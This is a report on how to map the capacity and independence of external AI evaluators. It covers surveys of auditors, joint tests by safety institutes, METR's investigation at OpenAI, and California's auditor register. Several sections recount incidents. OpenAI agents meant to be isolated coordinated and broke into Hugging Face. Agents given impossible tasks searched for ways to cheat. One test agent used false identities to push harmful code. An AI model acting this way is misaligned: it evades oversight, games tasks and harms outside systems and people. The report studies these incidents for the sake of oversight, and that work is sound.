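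Contract terms are also missing from most published documents, because the contracts that determine how long an evaluator had, what it could examine and what it could publish are almost always confidential. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes some of the terms on publication. Evaluators who test a model before release work under nondisclosure agreements and need the company's approval to publish, but they can publish without it if they test the released model independently. For its system cards, OpenAI uses excerpts that it agrees with the evaluator or writes together with it, and has the final say on what goes in. A short, mild paragraph in a card may therefore condense a long and critical report. Confidentiality can also prevent an evaluator from confirming that it worked on a model, even when a planner asks it directly.

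System cards cannot reveal organisations that no developer has hired, such as a university group that tests public models on its own initiative. Such a group may have the skills a ministry needs, so researchers also have to search outside developers' documents. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and added interviews with developers. It found developers' own reporting on these subjects sparse and often superficial, so a map based on release reports alone would have poorly represented who was working on them. Researchers can also compare the names in two separately compiled lists to help estimate how many organisations both have missed.

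It is hard to tell why a card names no outside evaluator. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to work with third parties if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". An OpenAI card may therefore name none because the company saw no need for one, considered the work infeasible, or found every suitable team busy. Only the last reason would be evidence of a shortage. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators also select their work, partly by how risky the system is and how much they expect to learn.

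### Citations and spare capacity

A citation in a system card is good evidence that an organisation completed some work for a particular developer, but very weak evidence that it could do more. If system cards cited all 11 evaluations that the hypothetical Tarnwick Labs completed in a year, Tarnwick would look like one of the most capable evaluators in the field. The cards would not mention its existing commitments or that some of the evaluations were reduced in scope.

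Frequent citation could mean that an evaluator has no spare capacity. When several developers cite the same few evaluators, those teams may have plenty of staff, or the developers may all be competing for the same people. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lends some support to the second explanation. It names METR, Apollo and SecureBio as external evaluators and reports that such organisations often work under significant resource constraints. An evaluator that nobody cites might have all its staff available, but it might also be untested.

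The dates on an evaluator's reports can give a cautious minimum for its capacity. If they show that it completed three full evaluations in one quarter, it could manage three with the staff, access and funding it had then. Counting evaluations in its busiest quarter gives a better idea of throughput than counting its citations over several years, if the researcher checks the scope of each evaluation. To estimate next quarter's capacity from this minimum, a planner also needs to know who has left, what work the evaluator has already promised and which developers will give it access. Evaluators rarely publish any of this, so someone has to ask them.

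## Asking the practitioners: interviews, questionnaires and public consultations

A planner has to ask evaluators directly what work they have turned down, what their contracts forbid, where their staff lose time and whether they would work for a government. Researchers have questioned AI auditors several times since 2022, but the earlier studies mostly reached people who audit hiring software, online platforms and similar products, and included few who test frontier models.

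### Who answered

Two older studies serve as a baseline. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed people who audit algorithms or do related work. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed people who build or use them.

More recently, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen asked practitioners what it would take to turn AI assurance into a profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology published the results as *Going pro?* (2025). Partnership on AI held consultations through 2025 for its series of reports on assurance. It also ran a workshop with Britain's National Physical Laboratory in Glasgow in March 2026, which Pratt describes in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*. NTIA instead published a request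 for comment that anyone could answer.

| Source | Who answered | How they came to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Costanza-Chock and colleagues | 152 survey replies, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit; 10 interviews | The survey went to contacts at 189 organisations that the researchers had listed |
| Ojewale and colleagues | 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, in 27 interviews | The researchers' own professional networks, then referrals |
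| Groves and colleagues | 15 interviews with auditors, model evaluators, and people from standards and training bodies | Wide recruitment, including people with a background in fields such as privacy |
| Partnership on AI | Participants in online and in-person consultations | A working group of 21 people guided the project |
| NTIA | Companies, trade bodies, nonprofits and academics | They chose to write in |

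These samples contain less independent evidence than their totals suggest. Only 11 people in the 2022 survey identified themselves as third-party auditors, and eight or nine of the 35 practitioners in the tools study took part in a single interview with government staff. The samples are also geographically narrow. In the tools study, 22 of the 27 interviews were in North America, and the 2022 survey had one reply each from auditors in Africa, Asia and South America. A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta would learn almost nothing from either study about the local supply of auditors.

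### Teams and skills

The practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that assurance needs technical knowledge, legal knowledge and risk management experience. They thought one person was unlikely to have all three in depth, and preferred teams of specialists who could explain their work to each other. So a planner should count complete teams. If a country has ten qualified data scientists, three risk specialists and two lawyers who understand AI, and each team needs one of each, it can field two teams, and training ten more data scientists would not add a third.

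Skills also go out of date. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. That is one person's guess, but if it is roughly right, a list of competent evaluators from 2024 would be a poor guide to who can test agents now. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, makes a similar point in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. He says that if a company hasn't built a way to run repeatable tests of its agent, an outside auditor can at best attack the system looking for faults, or test small components and judge the whole from the results.

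### Where the time goes, and what contracts forbid

Practitioners describe a lot of work that never appears in a list of finished assessments. Only 7% of the auditors in the 2022 survey used a standardised framework and set of tools. A journalist who writes programs to collect data from websites told Ojewale and colleagues that these programs break all the time and take a huge amount of work to keep running. About half of the 390 tools in the catalogue help auditors choose or manage standards, but Ojewale and colleagues found only two designed for communicating an audit's results and about a dozen that gave auditors controlled access to a company's data or models.

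Even deciding what to test takes time. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to help the client define good performance in every engagement. An evaluator's estimate of 20 days for a test may therefore leave out weeks of preparation, so a questionnaire should cover both preparation and testing time.

Contracts limit what auditors can achieve. Of the 43 auditors who answered Costanza-Chock and colleagues on this subject, 28 said they lacked a commitment from the client to fix problems within a set time, and 16 said they lacked the ability to publish a report. Cathy O'Neil, head of the audit firm ORCAA, said she could not insist on publication because clients would not hire her. A ministry that wants to see results would have to require them in the contract or by law.

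Costanza-Chock and colleagues also found that half of third-party auditors lacked access to the data or technical details they needed, compared with 58% of second-party auditors and no internal ones. The contrast with internal auditors is believable, but at most five third-party auditors reported this problem. Interviews by Ojewale and colleagues help to explain the lack of access. One civil society auditor said that access usually goes to people willing to say nice things about the technology. Others objected that they often had to disclose a study's purpose before a platform would grant access, which gives the company a chance to prepare.

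Liability is another constraint that counting firms would not reveal. Fathom reports that the question of who pays when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm is almost entirely unresolved, and argues that this discourages new evaluators. Brown wants specialist insurance for auditors. If qualified people stay out because they fear lawsuits, a government could probably bring them in faster by clarifying liability than by paying for new degree courses.

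The studies are much less help on refused work and willingness to serve a government. Neither Costanza-Chock and colleagues nor Groves and colleagues report how often auditors turned work away or whether they would accept a contract from a ministry.

### Too few evaluators or too few customers?

Many of those who wrote to NTIA described a shortage of people. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) saw a "substantial gap" between demand for experts in responsible AI and the supply of professionals ready to do the work. Sellers of assurance tend to complain instead of too little demand. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, writes that demand for external assurance is well below where it needs to be. In the 2022 survey, auditors ranked clients' reluctance to be audited and the cost of an audit as their two biggest barriers.

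Both complaints can be true, because NTIA's respondents were talking about how much checking society needs, while the sellers were talking about orders. The two groups may also mean different services. A firm that reviews companies' AI policies could be short of customers while every team able to test a model for biological risk is fully booked. A new audit duty would quickly bring orders to the policy reviewer but do little for anyone waiting for a biological-risk test. Planners should therefore ask whether there is enough capacity for each kind of assurance work separately.

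An open request for comment is a good way to discover disagreements like this one, as well as organisations the government has never heard of. It is cheap, and respondents can raise problems that officials would not have thought to ask about. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), for example, the Center for Democracy and Technology warned NTIA that companies may avoid hiring auditors who are truly independent and rigorous. Auditors who need the business would then have a reason to be less independent and rigorous.

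The comments tend to match the interests of the organisations that sent them. IAPP, which sells training, reported a shortage of trained professionals. ForHumanity, which trains and certifies AI auditors, recommended certification. The American Institute of CPAs, which represents accountants, recommended licences, professional standards and peer review similar to those accountants already have. They may still be right, but ten comments in favour of certification are weaker evidence than ten independent observations.

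NTIA recognised "possible deficiencies" in the supply, resources and independence of evaluators, but did not estimate the size of the shortfall. It favoured federal help with access to systems, education, research, prizes, data and computing power. It also wanted the government to hire people, build its own capacity to evaluate AI, and act as a backstop to make sure that independent auditors do adequate work. It warned that concentrating certification in a few bodies could artificially restrict the supply of evaluators.

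### How far to trust the answers

The people who reply to a survey may differ from those who don't. Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 people, and 56 of the 152 who replied were auditors. If auditors were k times as likely to reply as everyone else on the list, the number of auditors on it would be

438 × 56 / (56 + 96k)

If both groups were equally likely to reply (k = 1), the list contains about 161 auditors. If auditors were twice as likely to reply, it contains about 99, and if they were half as likely, about 236. The replies are consistent with all three estimates, so only a follow-up of people who did not answer could show which is closest.

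Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people were involved in several of them. Raji worked on both baseline studies. Gemma Galdon Clavell of the audit firm Eticas and Adam Leon Smith of the AIQI Consortium gave interviews for *Going pro?* and sit on Partnership on AI's working group, as does Bogen, one of the paper's three lead authors. Brown spoke both to Fathom and to Groves and colleagues. The working group has members from Microsoft, Mastercard and Britain's AI Security Institute, but nobody from METR, Apollo Research or SecureBio.

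Some participants also have something to sell. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* presents its project as a joint effort by Partnership on AI and Resaro, an assurance company. Wahl, who praises one of the resulting reports, works for Armilla, a vendor whose head of distribution took part in the workshop behind it. When Groves and colleagues asked who should set standards or certify practitioners, several interviewees suggested their own organisations. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees' incentives may conflict.

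Whether a firm exaggerates its capacity probably depends on why it thinks the government is asking. A firm that expects a contract has reason to claim that it can start immediately. If the government is deciding whether to subsidise training, the same firm might stress how badly it needs staff.

In the 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, few auditors supported their general claims with documentation. Of 46 auditors, 19 said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to documentation of having done so. Of the 43 asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several cited confidentiality agreements, so a missing document does not prove that a claim is false, but it does prevent a planner from checking the claim.

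Respondents may also interpret the same question differently. Product assessors would count a paid audit firm as a third party, but Costanza-Chock and colleagues, like Groves and colleagues, reserve the term for assessors that have no contract with the company. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that audit firms are the second party and that the accreditors above them are the third. An audit firm asked "How many third-party assessments did you complete last year?" could truthfully give a different number under each definition. Practitioners also use the word "audit" differently. Some with a background in finance wanted to reserve it for a precise, regulated activity, while others used it as shorthand for whatever service they sold.

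### Five questions whose answers can be checked

A ministry, or an agency such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would get more from a questionnaire or request for information if it asked for names, dates and documents. It should describe the work it has in mind, for example a test of whether an unreleased model can carry out a cyberattack, and then ask:

| Question | Evidence to request | What a check could reveal |
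|---|---|---|
| 1. Who, by name, would do this work, and how many days is each person free next quarter? | CVs and employment or subcontracting agreements | Several organisations relying on the same specialists |
| 2. Which assessments of this kind have you completed in the past 12 months, with what scope and on what dates? | Reports, with secrets removed, or confirmation from the client | Assessments that were really advice or training, or that covered only part of the planned scope |
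| 3. What is the earliest date on which the named people could start? | A list of current commitments | Staff whom the organisation has already promised to someone else |
| 4. What does each developer give you in access, money or free use of its products, and on what terms? | Contracts and accounts | Conflicts of interest, or a ban on sharing findings with a government |
| 5. Which requests did you turn down in the past 12 months, and why? | Dated correspondence, or the other side's account | Whether staff, access, conflicts or liability set the limit |

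Asking the first question would have revealed the double counting of biologists in the Tarnwick Labs example. Answers to the fifth help a ministry decide whether to pay for more staff or press developers for better access.

Some evaluators will be unable to show their contracts. The ministry can ask the developer to confirm the terms or release the evaluator from confidentiality for this purpose, and mark the answer as unverified if the developer refuses. Answering a questionnaire is also voluntary, and a false answer usually carries no penalty, unlike a false entry in a register that requires the same disclosures by law.

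Checking every answer would take a lot of staff time, so the ministry could tell everyone in advance that it will check some replies at random. Suppose 40 organisations reply and four of them have invented an assessment. If officials check 15 replies, the probability that they find at least one of the four is

1 − (25 × 24 × 23 × 22) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.86

Finding one would be a reason to check the other 25.

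An organisation's willingness to work for a government is harder to verify, since saying yes on a form commits it to nothing. The ministry could offer a small paid standby agreement that commits the named people to start within, say, five business days of a call. Some organisations that said yes on the form will decline to sign, and the ministry would learn from their objections which terms it has to change.

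## Evaluators at work: joint tests and the investigations of 2026

The record of a finished evaluation shows who chose the tests, whose computers ran them and who could have stopped the work, as well as the skills an evaluator might describe in a questionnaire. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) develops a framework for reading such records and applies it to evaluation projects in Africa and to joint tests by national AI safety institutes.

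### Control over design and control over infrastructure

The framework's name, PAAI, stands for the four things it examines: power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power over an evaluation has two parts. Design authority is the right to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that an evaluation depends on. If a university group writes its own test and runs it on free credits from the company whose model it is testing, the group has design authority, but the company can end the work by withdrawing the credits.

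Adan and colleagues also distinguish between setting the rules of an evaluation and adding tasks, data or translations under someone else's rules. An institute that contributes fifty questions to another institute's test influences the content but doesn't decide what counts as a wrong answer.

Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use the infrastructure: who is eligible, for how long, whether access can be renewed, and whether the evaluator runs the model or only receives its outputs. Adequacy means that the evaluation is rigorous enough for its purpose and suits the place where its results are meant to be used. A rigorous fraud test written for American bank customers might still miss the frauds that are common in Kenya.

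An evaluator is independent if it can choose what to test, publish its findings, repeat the test and continue working after the current project, all without anyone's approval. This standard requires more than financial independence from developers, so an evaluator that takes no fee still falls short if it cannot repeat the test.

Combining the two parts of power gives four configurations:

| Configuration | Who designs the evaluation | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
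|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, wholly or partly | Others | Hospitals in five African countries, which supplied ultrasound scans for a study run from Barcelona |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | AfroBench, a test of models in 64 African languages, which ran on credits from Google and OpenAI |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI in Uganda, which tested speech recognition with computing time paid for by a foundation |
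| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office, which ran cyber tests in a joint exercise but designed none |

The remedy depends on the configuration. Sunbird mainly needs money, and AfroBench needs computing time that no company can withdraw. More computers would have done little for the hospitals, because the study ran on a single ordinary graphics card and the team in Spain would still have designed it and analysed the scans.

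### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, reports and code repositories for projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Ten of the projects evaluated models or benchmarks, and two reviewed other people's evaluations or published evidence. Three researchers coded every project separately, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. They classified four projects as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence.

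Their main finding is that evaluators who controlled a project's design but not its infrastructure never had more than partial independence. Only two projects, Sunbird's and SAfriSenti, reached high independence, and both controlled their infrastructure as well as their design. In SAfriSenti, South African universities collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages. The project used university computers and paid cloud services, had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers to label the tweets.

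These two projects could stay independent at low cost because their work was small in scale. Sunbird's study, for example, used about 20 hours of processor time. A government would want a frontier evaluator to have access to unreleased models or to the internals of proprietary ones, but none of the 12 projects documented such access. A ministry therefore can't assume that a similar budget would secure the same independence for a frontier evaluator.

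The finding is also partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so an evaluator without infrastructure is bound to score lower.

Another weakness is how Adan and colleagues coded free credits. Under their rule, a foundation grant gives an evaluator control of its infrastructure, while credits from a provider give it only partial control. They therefore coded Lelapa AI, a South African company that used free Microsoft credits, as "partial". But they coded infrastructure as wholly external for Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, three other African-led language tests that also used providers' credits. The difference may be justified. Uhura, for example, tested models belonging to the companies that controlled its access, while Lelapa tested its own. If all three were recoded as "partial", though, the two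 reviews would be the only projects left with full design authority and no infrastructure authority. The practical warning would still hold, because all four projects that used credits reached only partial independence.

### What ten institutes did in three joint tests

The international network of AI safety institutes published three joint testing exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten member institutes did in them:

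| Exercises in which the institute ran models | Institutes | Their part in leading and design |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Singapore and the United Kingdom | Among the leaders every time |
| Two | Australia | Never led, but designed new parts both times |
| One | Japan and the United States | Each was among the leaders once |
| One | France, Korea and the EU AI Office | Never led; France designed new parts in two exercises, Korea in one and the EU AI Office in none |
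| None | Kenya and Canada | Never led; Kenya designed new parts in one exercise and Canada in none |

The list of participants overstates how many institutes have shown they can test models. Of the ten listed, eight have a record of running a test, and only those of Singapore and the United Kingdom ran tests in all three exercises.

Kenya's role grew between the second exercise and the third. In February 2025 its staff judged the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. There is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise or having the right to repeat the tests.

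Kenya is the only lower-middle-income country in the table, but a shortage of resources does not necessarily explain its position, because Canada's record is much the same. Canadian staff translated, annotated and analysed, and the reports do not mention them running a model. Either country may have chosen this work. Adan and colleagues say that published documents cannot settle the question, and that a role missing from a report may have gone unreported. The report on the first exercise names only its three leaders, so the other seven institutes have no recorded role in it. Two of the 12 African projects are Kenya's part in the two later exercises, so the joint tests do not independently confirm the African findings.

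In the July 2025 exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the scoring. Disagreement was usually greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues argue that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring. The concern is fair, but their own records include a counterexample. Japan co-led the February exercise and ran its own tests, yet the scorer did worst in Japanese, with 18.9% disagreement.

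A capacity map should therefore credit each institute only with the work it did. Kenya's entry would list the ability to write fraud tasks and judge answers in Kiswahili, and would mark its ability to run models as unproven. The institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power. A planner could learn more by asking every participant to rerun a few of the joint tasks alone on a model of its choice. If Canada managed this within a week, it probably took its earlier role by choice rather than for lack of capacity.

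### METR inside OpenAI

Adan and colleagues plan to apply their framework to evaluators in rich countries. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face is a good case to try it on, because METR published the terms of the work in unusual detail.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days working at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits. It found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

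METR and OpenAI shared control over the investigation's design. They agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period the investigation would cover, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to its own systems. The two sides left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem, and the investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

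OpenAI controlled almost all of the infrastructure. It supplied the transcripts of what the agents did, the model METR used to analyse them and the credits to run that model. It also limited how fast METR could process tokens, at first to 40 million a minute and by the last visit to 400 million. METR could not question the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

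METR's access improved only because OpenAI agreed to improve it. The original plan was for two days on site, and for the first two visits METR had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After METR reported gaps, OpenAI invited it back and provided more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to an agent in its transcripts. It concluded that the agents it could see were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had declined to extend the work, METR would have published based on less than a quarter of those transcripts, with no right to demand the rest.

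### Too much to read

The three investigators spent six days on site, or 18 person-days in total, and also worked on the report between visits. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. No investigator could have read even one that long while on site, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. The credits they used came to about $22,000 per person-day on site.

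TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the analysis used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR's own report shows that the team used a model that had itself taken part, GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis, although it found no case of this.

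It did find ordinary mistakes. While preparing an early chart, one analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR says that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Sean O hEigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, quoted by TNW, said the field was supplementing "completely inadequate human time" with flawed and unproven tools.

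A rival company's model would have had no part in the attack, but using one would probably have required OpenAI to show a competitor its confidential transcripts. An evaluator could avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers, if one were good enough at the analysis. Evaluators that expect to do this kind of work should test open-weight models in advance.

### How independent was the result?

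OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR says it noted in the public report any other removal that was important to its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

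METR acknowledges that it wanted other companies to keep inviting outsiders in after incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

METR had different terms for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review confidential evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. One reader, commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents.

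METR's independence in this case was partial at best on the scale that Adan and colleagues use. Their definition of "partial" requires an evaluator to control its design and publication, and OpenAI was involved in both. METR removed one source of influence by refusing a fee, but this did not change who held the evidence. It could have paid for the credits, since $400,000 is about 3% of the contributions it received in 2024, but it could not have bought the transcripts. A government that wants the next investigation to be more independent would therefore achieve more by creating a legal right to the evidence than by subsidizing credits.

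Some evaluators also have personal or professional ties to AI developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined the board after the investigation had ended. Curi also notes that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to testing models.

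They are probably right about the skills, but Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that former employees of AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time, and that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. The independence entry in a capacity map should therefore list, with dates, the ties of the people who would do the work as well as those of their employer. An evaluator with 40 staff may have only a handful with no recent tie to a given developer, and that handful may not include its biologists or cybersecurity specialists.

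### Money is growing faster than staff

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The commitments are more than five times the 2024 total, but donors may pay them over several years. If they spread the $71 million over three years, METR would receive about $24 million a year, less than twice its 2024 contributions.

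The same caution applies to older announcements. In October 2024, the American research organisation RAND said that a group of philanthropic funders had committed about $38 million to RAND and METR for a joint project (RAND, 2024). That is nearly three times the contributions METR received in 2024, although some of the money was for RAND.

METR's staff has grown more slowly. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and CNBC reported fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, less than two and a half times as many. New donations can pay for hiring, but finding or training people who can lead an investigation like the one at OpenAI takes time.

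The dates of METR's work give some idea of how busy those people are. METR lists five reports in partnership with developers between March and August 2026. They range from a review of one part of an Anthropic risk report to the Frontier Risk Report on four companies, so the count is a poor measure of effort. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists a new round of risk assessments from August to October. The Hugging Face investigation was still under way in August. A government that called METR about a second emergency that month would have been competing with both for staff time.

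Vals AI has grown faster, from eight employees to about 30 during 2026, and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reported. But it builds tests of how well models perform tasks in particular industries, so its growth adds little to the supply of people who can assess biological risks or investigate a runaway agent. It is also a for-profit start-up, so in the long run it will depend on paying customers, which will put pressure on its independence.

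Outside evaluators are also few compared with the developers' own safety staff. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites an estimate that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full time on safety. Glass.ai, the data company that had earlier searched the web for British data assurance firms, produced the estimate, which has the same weakness of relying on public profiles. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said it was too low but gave no alternative figures. Even if 373 is right, METR's whole staff is less than 14% of that number.

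Some tests have costs beyond salaries and computing. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that responsibly testing whether a model can exploit serious unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the bidders. Ten would cost more than all the credits METR used at OpenAI. Some evaluators will be unable to afford this, and others may reasonably object to funding that market.

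Evaluators would need even more staff if they tested models during training instead of shortly before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, since most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A test in the last two weeks before a launch would not have included that model. Following a model through training could occupy the same evaluators for months.

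### When an evaluator's own test causes harm

An evaluator also has to run dangerous tests without hurting anyone. In 2026, Anthropic models breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. OpenAI models escaped their test restrictions in July and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face and the Australian and Canadian governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

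Outside evaluators have had failures too, including Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-resourced evaluators in the world. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to persuade a volunteer on a real software project to accept harmful code. After the institute's security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

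A short trial could easily have missed the problem. If every run had the same 10 in 122 chance of going wrong, the probability that five trial runs would all pass without incident is

(112/122)^5 ≈ 0.65

With 30 trial runs it falls to about 0.08. The real risk was less evenly spread than this implies, because 17 of the 19 actions came from a single Anthropic model, Mythos 5. A long trial with a different model might have found nothing. An evaluator therefore has to recheck its safeguards whenever it tests a new model, and a throughput figure from last year would not include the time this takes.

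More complicated tests are also harder to predict. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system of several agents adds many more sources of variation in the results. She was talking about accuracy, but the same variation makes it hard to predict what the agents will do to the systems around them.

Mistakes in a test can make an agent more likely to escape. The makers of the benchmark that OpenAI was using estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. METR found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, and this search led them to the channel they used to organise the attack. Evaluators usually remove faulty tasks to make scores accurate, but when agents are capable, removing them is also a safety measure.

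The British institute was discussing with METR an independent review of the institute's failure, according to MINT Research. METR has relevant experience because it had just investigated a similar incident. But TIME reported that the British government had worked with METR when it began testing models, so a planner judging the review's independence would want to know whether the two still work together. The review would also occupy some of METR's staff.

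Before counting an evaluator as competent in cybersecurity, a ministry should ask who last tried to break out of the evaluator's test environment, who watches the tests at night and who has the authority to stop them. For any past incident, it should also ask how long the evaluator took to notice the problem and how long it then took to stop the test. An evaluator with no incidents to report may have excellent safeguards, or its monitoring may be too weak to notice an agent escaping. The ministry can check which is true by staging a harmless mock escape without warning the staff on duty and timing their response.

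## Registers, licences and accreditation

A government can also require auditors to register before they do certain work. To register, they must disclose set facts and, under stricter schemes, pass a competence check. Unlike a voluntary questionnaire, this gives any auditor that wants the work a reason to provide the information.

The more checking officials do, the more a planner can learn from an official list of auditors. In simple registration, auditors submit information and the government publishes it. In accreditation, a recognised body formally finds that an organisation is competent to carry out specified kinds of assessment. A licence permits work that would be illegal without it.

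On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which is closer to accreditation. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes California as the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

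### Who has to register in California

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework it has to publish under California's SB 53 would probably count as a covered audit. A METR test of whether a model can complete long tasks by itself probably would not, because it would assess the model rather than the company's controls. Much frontier evaluation could therefore take place without registration.

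Auditors that register must give their business name and contact details, the California laws under which they audit, any certifications they hold, and a description of their services in at most 500 words. They must also submit a standard operating procedure in which they cite any standards they apply and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The agency publishes this information, except for trade secrets that the auditor has blacked out.

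An entry for Tarnwick Labs, the invented evaluator, might therefore contain its address, a paragraph about cyber testing and the name of a standard. Tarnwick would not have to disclose its eight evaluators, its 11 evaluations in the past year, its consultancy for developer A or its earliest start date. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have required auditors to list the types of AI system they audit and to describe their procedures in enough detail for an outsider to judge them. Both requirements would have helped a planner find out which auditors can do which work, but legislators removed them.

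The independence rules are stricter. An auditor can't take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although it can accept reasonable payment for the audit. It can't audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the audited company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, but they can accept one the day after it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months.

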